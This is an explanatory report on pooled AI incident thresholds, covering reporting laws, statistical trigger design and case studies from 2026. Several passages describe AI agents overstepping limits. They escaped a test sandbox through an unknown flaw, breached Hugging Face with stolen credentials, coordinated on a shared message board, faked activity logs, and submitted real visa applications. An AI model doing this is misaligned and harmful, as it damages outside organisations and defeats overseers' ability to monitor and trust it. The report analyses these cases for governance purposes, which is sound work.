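# Pooled incident thresholds across AI developers and what they miss

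## Incidents, exposure and triggers

A pooled incident threshold is a rule that requires action when safety incidents across several AI developers reach an agreed total or rate. The developers report their incidents to a common body, which adds them up. The required action may be an investigation, an order for extra safeguards or a pause in some kind of work. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have older systems that count events across many operators, and fisheries have older systems that count catches.

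The idea became practical for AI in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, by TechRadar's count (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). One of these cases was a breach of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. According to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days three federal agencies published definitions and described channels for reports.

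### Incidents, near misses and severity

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, though the exact definition differs a good deal between the schemes that count incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives that definition and separately defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

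The American agencies' guidance of 16 October 2026 instead defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The incident need not harm anyone outside the company. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in text the agent reads, do not count. (The official phrase is "SI control incident". A recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management*, by Raunak and Cihon (2026), two officials at the US standards agency NIST, had proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from the misuse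 or malfunction of AI systems.

One case from 2026 shows how much an incident count can depend on the definition used. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model went to the State Department's live site and used the real form. In May and August it submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer, who describes the case, thinks it looks much like a control incident. It is hard to match the case to any harm on the OECD's list, so under an OECD-style scheme it might count as a hazard or not count at all. Anyone who does record it still has to decide whether it was one incident or 20.

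A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some writers count near misses as incidents, including Wei and Heim (2025), whose *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. Counting near misses separately from harmful incidents makes totals easier to interpret, because near misses are much more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported events did major harm and 82% did none, and an estimate that near misses in medicine occur up to 300 times as often as harms. Including near misses in a pooled count therefore provides far more data, but the total will mostly reflect how many near misses occur and how willing people are to report them.

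Severity is the size of the harm. The OECD's reporting form has five levels, rising from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. Other schemes use numbered levels. A plain count ignores severity, so a quarter with 20 nuisances and a quarter with 19 nuisances and a death give the same total. A scheme can account for severity by counting only events above a certain level, or by keeping a separate count for each level.

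### From a report to an action

Three steps lie between an event and a response, and each needs a rule of its own.

1. Someone reports the event. The reporting threshold is the rule that decides whether a single event must be reported.
2. The body that receives the reports adds them up, over some period and for some group of developers.
3. The total sets off action. The trigger is the rule that decides when.

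Events below the reporting threshold never reach the pooled total, however good the trigger is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, favours narrow, precise reporting duties and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. This would keep officials from being overwhelmed by reports, but it would also leave the most plentiful early signals out of any compulsory count. The brief warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not create the capacity to act on them.

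AI law has so far dealt mainly with reporting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of escalation rules on ten documented incidents and variations on them, and compares the rules with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Both laws assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite the fake sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate a two or a three on a five-level scale, while millions of them together reach four or five. European rules for financial firms, by contrast, require a firm to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger for continuing, low-level harms that fires when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, and they know of no AI framework that has one.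 According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), no one in the EU has a mandate to consolidate the reports that different authorities receive.

A pooled trigger tests the combined count or rate of all participating developers, while a per-developer trigger tests each developer's own record. A mixed trigger fires if either test is met. These names describe only whose figures are tested. Who must respond is decided separately, and may not be the same developers.

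| Whose figures trip the trigger | One developer responds | All developers respond |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Its developer restricts or withdraws it | Every developer checks its own models for the same fault |
| One developer | That developer faces an investigation | Every developer pauses the kind of work that went wrong |
| The pool | Investigators trace the rise to a developer, which then acts | Every developer slows down or adds safeguards |

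The October guidance has a small version of such a mismatch within a single company. After a control incident, the developer should shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and check whether they had the same failure. Deciding who should respond is harder between companies. If every developer must respond when the pooled total reaches the trigger, careful developers bear the burden of a careless one's incidents. If only the responsible developer must respond, someone has to identify it, and the total alone isn't enough to do that.

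### Exposure, and two meanings of "per unit"

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could occur; Mengesha and colleagues call it "the opportunity for harm to occur". They argue that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people notice and report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A doubling of reports could come from a change in any of these.

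Self-driving cars offer the clearest example, because California makes companies record the miles their test cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides incidents by those miles to get a rate. A rate is needed because a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. But severe crashes are so rare that comparing companies on them takes hundreds of millions of miles, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

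For general-purpose AI, the denominator might be agent-hours (one agent at work for one hour), conversations or test runs. It has to measure the same kind of activity that produced the incidents. The disclosures of 2026 concerned agents in training and testing, so dividing them by hours of customer use would give a meaningless rate. Rough figures suggest that counts and rates for AI can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports an index of AI use that rises substantially faster than an index of incidents. The study treats this only as an indication of direction, because it has three annual data points and its incident index combines near misses with harms.

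A per-unit trigger is set on incidents divided by exposure. For example, the US aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, quotes this figure but expresses doubt that anyone can yet set such a number for AI, given how little incident data exists.

"Per unit" can also mean per deployed model, as when a rule allows each model three incidents a quarter. The two meanings can lead to different conclusions. If one model has three incidents in 30 million agent-hours and another has three in one million, their counts per model are equal, but the second has 30 times as many incidents per agent-hour. In a per-unit trigger, the unit is always an amount of use, whether the trigger covers one model, one deployment, one developer or the whole pool. A fixed allowance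 for each model is a different rule, a per-model limit.

### Chance, false alarms and sensitivity

Incident counts go up and down even when nothing has changed. The usual model for this is the Poisson model, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. It needs only one number, the expected count λ (lambda), which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The chance of exactly k events is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. A developer that expects one incident a quarter has a 37% chance of having none in a given quarter, a 37% chance of exactly one, and an 8% chance of three or more.

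The standard deviation, the typical size of the swings, is the square root of λ. For an expected count of 2, it is about 1.4, or 70% of the count. For an expected count of 20, it is about 4.5, or 22%. Large counts therefore vary proportionally less than small ones.

Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of course slides on factory quality control, lists 20 computer-generated random counts with a constant expected value of 2. The counts range from 0 to 5. Anyone reading them as quarterly incident reports would see a quiet spell, then a bad quarter, then an improvement, all due to chance.

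A trigger has to distinguish such swings from real change. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it fires in a period when nothing has changed, and its sensitivity is the chance that it fires in a period when risk has risen. The slides put the alarm line three standard deviations above the expected value, at 6.24, so it takes seven events to cross it. Under the Poisson model, that happens by chance in about one period out of 220. But if the true rate doubles from 2 to 4, the count reaches seven in only 11% of periods. Lowering the line to five events raises the sensitivity to 37% and the false-alarm rate to about 5%, and one of the 20 random counts would then have set off an alarm.

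No threshold removes the trade-off between missing real changes and raising false alarms, though more exposure or a longer wait eases it. Adding more tests does not help by itself, because using several together increases both sensitivity and false alarms, according to Minitab's *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability*, a guide to statistical software for manufacturers. False alarms are expensive in a factory because workers must stop the process and look for a cause. In the course notes *SPC or On Line QC*, Maghsoodloo counts a signal as false when that search finds nothing. Outside a simulation there is often no better way to tell, although the investigator may have missed a cause.

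The Poisson model fits some AI data tolerably. Abraham and colleagues collected 75 self-driving incidents from a public database, covering 128 months at an average of 0.59 a month. No incidents occurred in 57% of the months, close to the 56% the model predicts. This is only weak support, because they also describe cycles of crisis and recovery in the series, which a steady rate would not produce. The model fails more plainly when one fault causes many events, as with the 20 visa applications. If a scheme counts each event separately, totals will vary more than the model predicts, and a trigger designed with the model will give more false alarms than intended.

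### Five invented developers

A single example with invented numbers allows triggers to be compared on equal terms. Five developers, A to E, run 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 million agent-hours a quarter, 100 million in all. Each normally has 0.2 incidents per million agent-hours, so the expected quarterly counts are 8, 6, 3, 2 and 1, or 20 for the pool.

The example also assumes that incidents are independent and equally severe, and that developers report every one in the quarter it happens. Real schemes will fall short of all these conditions to some degree. In normal times, the pool's total lies between 12 and 28 in about 94 quarters out of 100, while E, with one expected incident per quarter, reports none in about 37 out of 100.

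Two changes in incident rates test the triggers. In the concentrated rise, E's rate goes up fivefold, to one incident per million agent-hours, and the other four developers' rates stay the same. In the spread rise, all five rates go up by half, to 0.3.

| Developer | Agent-hours (millions) | Expected incidents, normal | Expected, concentrated rise | Expected, spread rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
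| B | 30 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Pool | 100 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

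## Reporting thresholds decide what reaches the pool

The example with five developers assumes that every incident is counted. Suppose instead that the reporting rule admits only the most serious tenth of each developer's incidents. The pool's expected count falls from 20 a quarter to 2, and the spread rise increases it only to 3. That increase is 0.7 of a standard deviation, well within ordinary chance, whereas the rise from 20 to 30 under full reporting is 2.2 standard deviations. Developer E's fivefold rise takes it from an expected 0.1 reports a quarter to 0.5, so E would still file nothing in about 61% of quarters, compared with fewer than 1% under full reporting.

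The AI laws now in force set the bar a good deal higher than one incident in ten.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which the California Legislature (2025), in *Senate Bill No. 53*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since January 2026 their developers have had to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

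1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

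A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

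Because the threshold applies to a "single incident," officials cannot add up harms from separate incidents. If an agent stole $900 million from one bank in March and $900 million from another in June, neither theft would pass the $1 billion threshold unless officials treated the two as one incident.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the public will get an anonymised annual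 summary.

### Europe, New York and Washington

The European bar is lower. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
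- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the Act's definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes the definition, notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

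New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), both laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but they define an incident essentially as California does. A pool fed by all three states would therefore receive the same rare events as one fed by California alone, but sooner.

All three laws also place the duty to report on frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this too narrow in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new regulation. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages reports about non-frontier models but does not require them, so an outbreak of such worms might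 add nothing to a pool of reports from frontier developers.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their limits. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors, but that test concerns the share price, not the model's behaviour. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that demanded disclosure in October, called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a process for reporting incidents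 to federal officials, as Hoefer recounts.

A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their guidance, which has the broadest scope of these schemes but the least force. Its examples of control incidents include contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised payments, according to National Law Review. It also covers the "control near-miss", an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance asks developers to share both kinds with NIST and the NSA, but sharing is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

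A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would legally require developers to report a broad range of events. The Commerce Department would designate the models that pose significant risks, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one was hurt.

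| Scheme | What developers report | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Law since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Law from the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Law |
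| US agencies' guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None fixed | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery | Bill |

### The Hugging Face breach

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and was running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, exploited it and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their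 test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, and the company later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. Investigators from METR, a non-profit research organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and some 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

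At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The statute largely bears them out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the four kinds of incident one by one. Three require actual harm on a scale that the breach did not cause, which leaves only the fourth, deception of the developer. They saw three conditions to satisfy there:

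- The models had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this uncertain, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception had to fall outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
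- The episode had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

METR's finding about the faked logs makes the first condition easier to meet than it looked in July. It does much less to satisfy the last one, and a developer has to report only if all of them are met. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk, but the law requires a report only if this is already known.

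Mission Local found that SB 53 also did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta, or an earlier one in which agents tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. By the end of November, no breakout had clearly met the legal definition, according to Fischer and Presta. A pool of California's mandatory reports would therefore have contained few or no cases from the months in which companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action. Officials also could not have been confident that a low count meant few reportable incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of the State Assembly, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

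In Europe, OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property. However, the Commission's non-binding guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

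A further dispute concerns testing, which the Act largely exempts. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on sale. Under that reading, a European count would leave out most of 2026's known cases, because they began in training or testing.

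The AI Office found OpenAI's account insufficient, and in October it requested more information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. But the Commission's spokesperson says it has only sent requests so far. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

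The same breach therefore adds one incident to a European total and none to a Californian total. Under the US agencies' definition it would almost certainly be a control incident, because the agents left the bounds OpenAI had set for them and nobody had told them to. The counting rule would determine whether it counted as one incident or as one for each company whose systems the agents entered.

### Deadlines start at discovery

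The California deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, but much of the delay in 2026 came before discovery. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. No deadline would have started for those three if Anthropic had not searched.

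Companies have also been slow to report incidents after discovering them when no deadline applied. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

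Manifold Security collected 59 publicly reported cases, between July 2025 and September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. If a pool adds up reports every quarter, an incident that happens at a random point in a 91-day quarter and is disclosed 70 days later has a 77% chance of being counted in the next quarter. The pool can correct for this by dating incidents by when they happened, but it must then keep revising past quarters, and the latest quarter will always look better than it was.

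### A stress test of ten incidents

The Hugging Face breach is a single case, and a law could miss it through bad luck in the wording. Gomez and colleagues looked for more general faults. They took features that recur in AI law and in the rules for public health, finance, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and built eight criteria into a flowchart:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, take it out of scope?
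3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Has it done harm of a recognised kind, and does the harm reach level four or five on a five-level scale?
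6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. If the event was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

Each event has one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. So the bar is higher than for a report to a national regulator.

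| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of Grok make fake sexual images on a mass scale | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
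| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

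The flowchart worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. Gomez and colleagues attributed its weaker results to four design patterns, which they also found in the AI Act and SB 53.

The first pattern is that some thresholds require confirmed harm even for risks that officials need to hear about beforehand. A developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Public health rules avoid this problem for the worst diseases. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, for example, a country must report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53 as covering stolen weights if death, injury or property damage follows, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty itself requires death or bodily injury, so the gap is somewhat wider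 than they suggest.

Another pattern is assessing each incident alone, which hides harms that build up. A third is setting a threshold that nobody can apply in practice, or one so high that serious incidents fall below it. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. California's two numerical thresholds are clear enough, but a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

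The last pattern is treating every harm as a separate event. Some harms have no start or end. According to OpenAI's published figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If such a condition counts as an incident, it counts in every period, so a trigger must either fire permanently or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues therefore want the trigger to respond to abnormal changes in such harms rather than to their presence.

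The test is limited evidence because it covered only ten incidents, other assessors might have judged some of them differently, and Gomez and colleagues applied their own flowchart, not the two laws. The image and psychological cases escalated because assessors judged each as a cluster, even though neither reached level four in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale has no way to add those scores up. The case for grouping harms is strong, but the test does not show that existing severity scales can handle the groups.

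### Grouping harms that are each too small

Incidents below the reporting threshold add nothing to the pool, however many there are. This particularly affects pooled triggers, which are meant to detect many modest events across many companies. They cannot do that if each company has already filtered those events out.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers a way round this. Banks and other financial firms must report major computer incidents, and DORA's detailed rules set measurable thresholds for what counts as major. Gomez and colleagues list several, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a cost above €100,000. Firms must also review their smaller incidents. Those that share an apparent root cause and have happened at least twice in six months count as one major incident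 if together they meet the criteria. If a faulty update causes three outages at a bank and each costs €40,000, their combined cost of €120,000 exceeds the cost threshold, though no single outage does.

Grouping can also make a count smaller. Under a rule like DORA's, the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would probably become one incident with one root cause. Millions of fake images that each fell below the threshold would become one serious incident. Both results seem sensible and bring the data closer to the Poisson model's assumption that events are independent.

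The method requires knowledge of root causes and a body that can see incidents across companies, and AI reporting mostly lacks both. Only 24% of Manifold's 59 cases came with a full disclosure of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. A financial firm groups only its own incidents, but psychological harm from chatbots appears at several developers, each of which might see too little of it to report. Adding these harms up would require the developers to measure the same thing. OpenAI publishes figures on risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic publishes figures on conversations with the potential to disempower users, and the two measures overlap but are not the same.

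Even a perfect pool of developers' reports would have missed some of the ten incidents in the stress test. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence operations, and no developer's data would have revealed the pattern.

### Low thresholds and the flood of reports

Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy, but officials might then receive more reports than they could handle. At the highest ratio that Wei and Heim cite from medicine, 300 near misses to one harm, the five invented developers would send about 6,000 near-miss reports a quarter along with their 20 incidents. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping mandatory duties narrow because an office that has to read every report could easily overlook the one that matters.

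Not every report needs the same content, speed or reader. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so states could apply them to many more events with little added burden and reserve the present narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Events that need no emergency response could go into periodic reports. For urgent events, a developer could send a brief notice at once and the details after dealing with the problem. They would also let developers anonymise and combine some reports, so that finding a fault does not lead straight to punishment.

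Arnold and Llerena also warn against basing the reporting duty on a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company could then reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

A scheme with tiers should also total each tier separately, because a change can show up in near misses when harms are too rare to show it. Developer E, with one expected incident a quarter, would have about 300 expected near misses, with a standard deviation of 17. A 25% rise in near misses, to 375, would stand out clearly, but the same rise in incidents, from 1 to 1.25, would be undetectable. This works only if near misses rise in step with harms and E reports them at a constant rate, and the constant rate is doubtful when reporting is voluntary.

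*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations, the first of which is to make reporting of near misses mandatory. As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues knew of no binding AI framework that required this, although aviation, industrial safety and finance all have precedents. GovAI would also include incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would settle the current dispute over the EU's rules.

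Several of its other recommendations concern the quality of what the pool receives:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- plans to fix failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons with the industry.

Attribution matters more for some triggers than for others. When Hugging Face detected its attacker, nobody outside OpenAI could have attributed the incident to a developer. A pooled total can include such an event immediately, but someone must identify the agent before the event can enter a developer's own record.

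GovAI's remaining recommendation is to test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains that companies might need this protection because a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Without some protection, a lower threshold gives companies more reasons to interpret the rules narrowly, even without any deliberate under-reporting.

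*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It calls for the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to develop ways of checking what companies tell it. Sorting matters more for a pool than for a single company's reports, because the receiving office must apply one standard to events that each developer has described in its own terms.

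## What pooling detects and what it hides

An office that receives incident reports from several developers can read each developer's file separately or add the files together. The argument for adding them has four steps:

1. Serious incidents are rare.
2. One developer therefore has too few of them to show whether its rate has changed.
3. Developers share causes of failure, such as similar methods, similar tests and the same suppliers, so their rates tend to rise together.
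4. The combined record therefore shows a rise sooner than any single record would.

The case for pooling depends mostly on the claim that incidents at different developers have shared causes. If only one developer's rate rises, including the other developers' counts only adds noise.

### Rare events and short records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs. A smaller developer with the same rate and 10,000 runs would expect 0.2 incidents and would have an 81% chance of finding none. At twice that rate, it would still have a 65% chance of finding none, so it could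 learn almost nothing from finding no incidents.

The same percentage rise stands out more from chance in a record that normally holds more incidents. If the rate goes up by a fraction f, the expected count λ goes up by f × λ, which is f × √λ standard deviations. In the spread rise, where all five invented developers' rates go up by half, the increase is 0.5 standard deviations for E, 1.4 for A and 2.2 for the pool. E would need five years to build up the 20 expected incidents that the pool has in one quarter. Its models and tests would probably change several times over those years, making the early figures a poor guide to the latest ones.

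Gomez and colleagues expect reliable baselines to require sustained data collection and, probably, aggregation across developers, because so few AI incidents have been recorded.

### One tester, four developers

The best evidence that incidents at different developers share causes comes from the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its hacking tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. All three had happened in "capture the flag" exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two victims Anthropic was able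 to reach by the end of July.

Other developers also used Irregular as a tester. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that its models had exploited a real website during a similar exercise, according to OpenAI (2026). A week later Meta confirmed a case, and Irregular said the cause was exactly the same fault that had affected Anthropic, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Google followed in September, after a newspaper had published the story. Irregular attributed Google's three cases to the same security issues, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

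| Developer | Incidents in Irregular's tests | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Three on 30 July, one on 9 September |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 August |
| Meta | 1 | 5 August |
| Google | 3 | 18 September |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had closely similar incidents, in which a model attacked a real company or website that had the same name as a fictional target.

Nine incidents at four developers, all involving one supplier's faulty set-up, are strong evidence for shared causes but weaker evidence for a trigger based on incident counts. The developers had made none of the nine public before Anthropic's search, although one of Anthropic's dated from January and Google's from May. An office adding up reports at the end of June would have had no sign of the fault. It came to light because OpenAI described what its agents had done, and Anthropic then checked its own logs for anything similar.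 One well-described incident was enough to prompt that search, without any count reaching a threshold.

Shared faults also make false alarms more common, because the incidents are no longer independent. Suppose every cause in the five-developer example produces two incidents instead of one, and the pool averages ten causes a quarter, so the expected total is still 20 incidents. The total then reaches 30 whenever 15 or more causes occur. By chance, it does so in 8.3% of quarters, compared with 2.2% if the incidents were independent.

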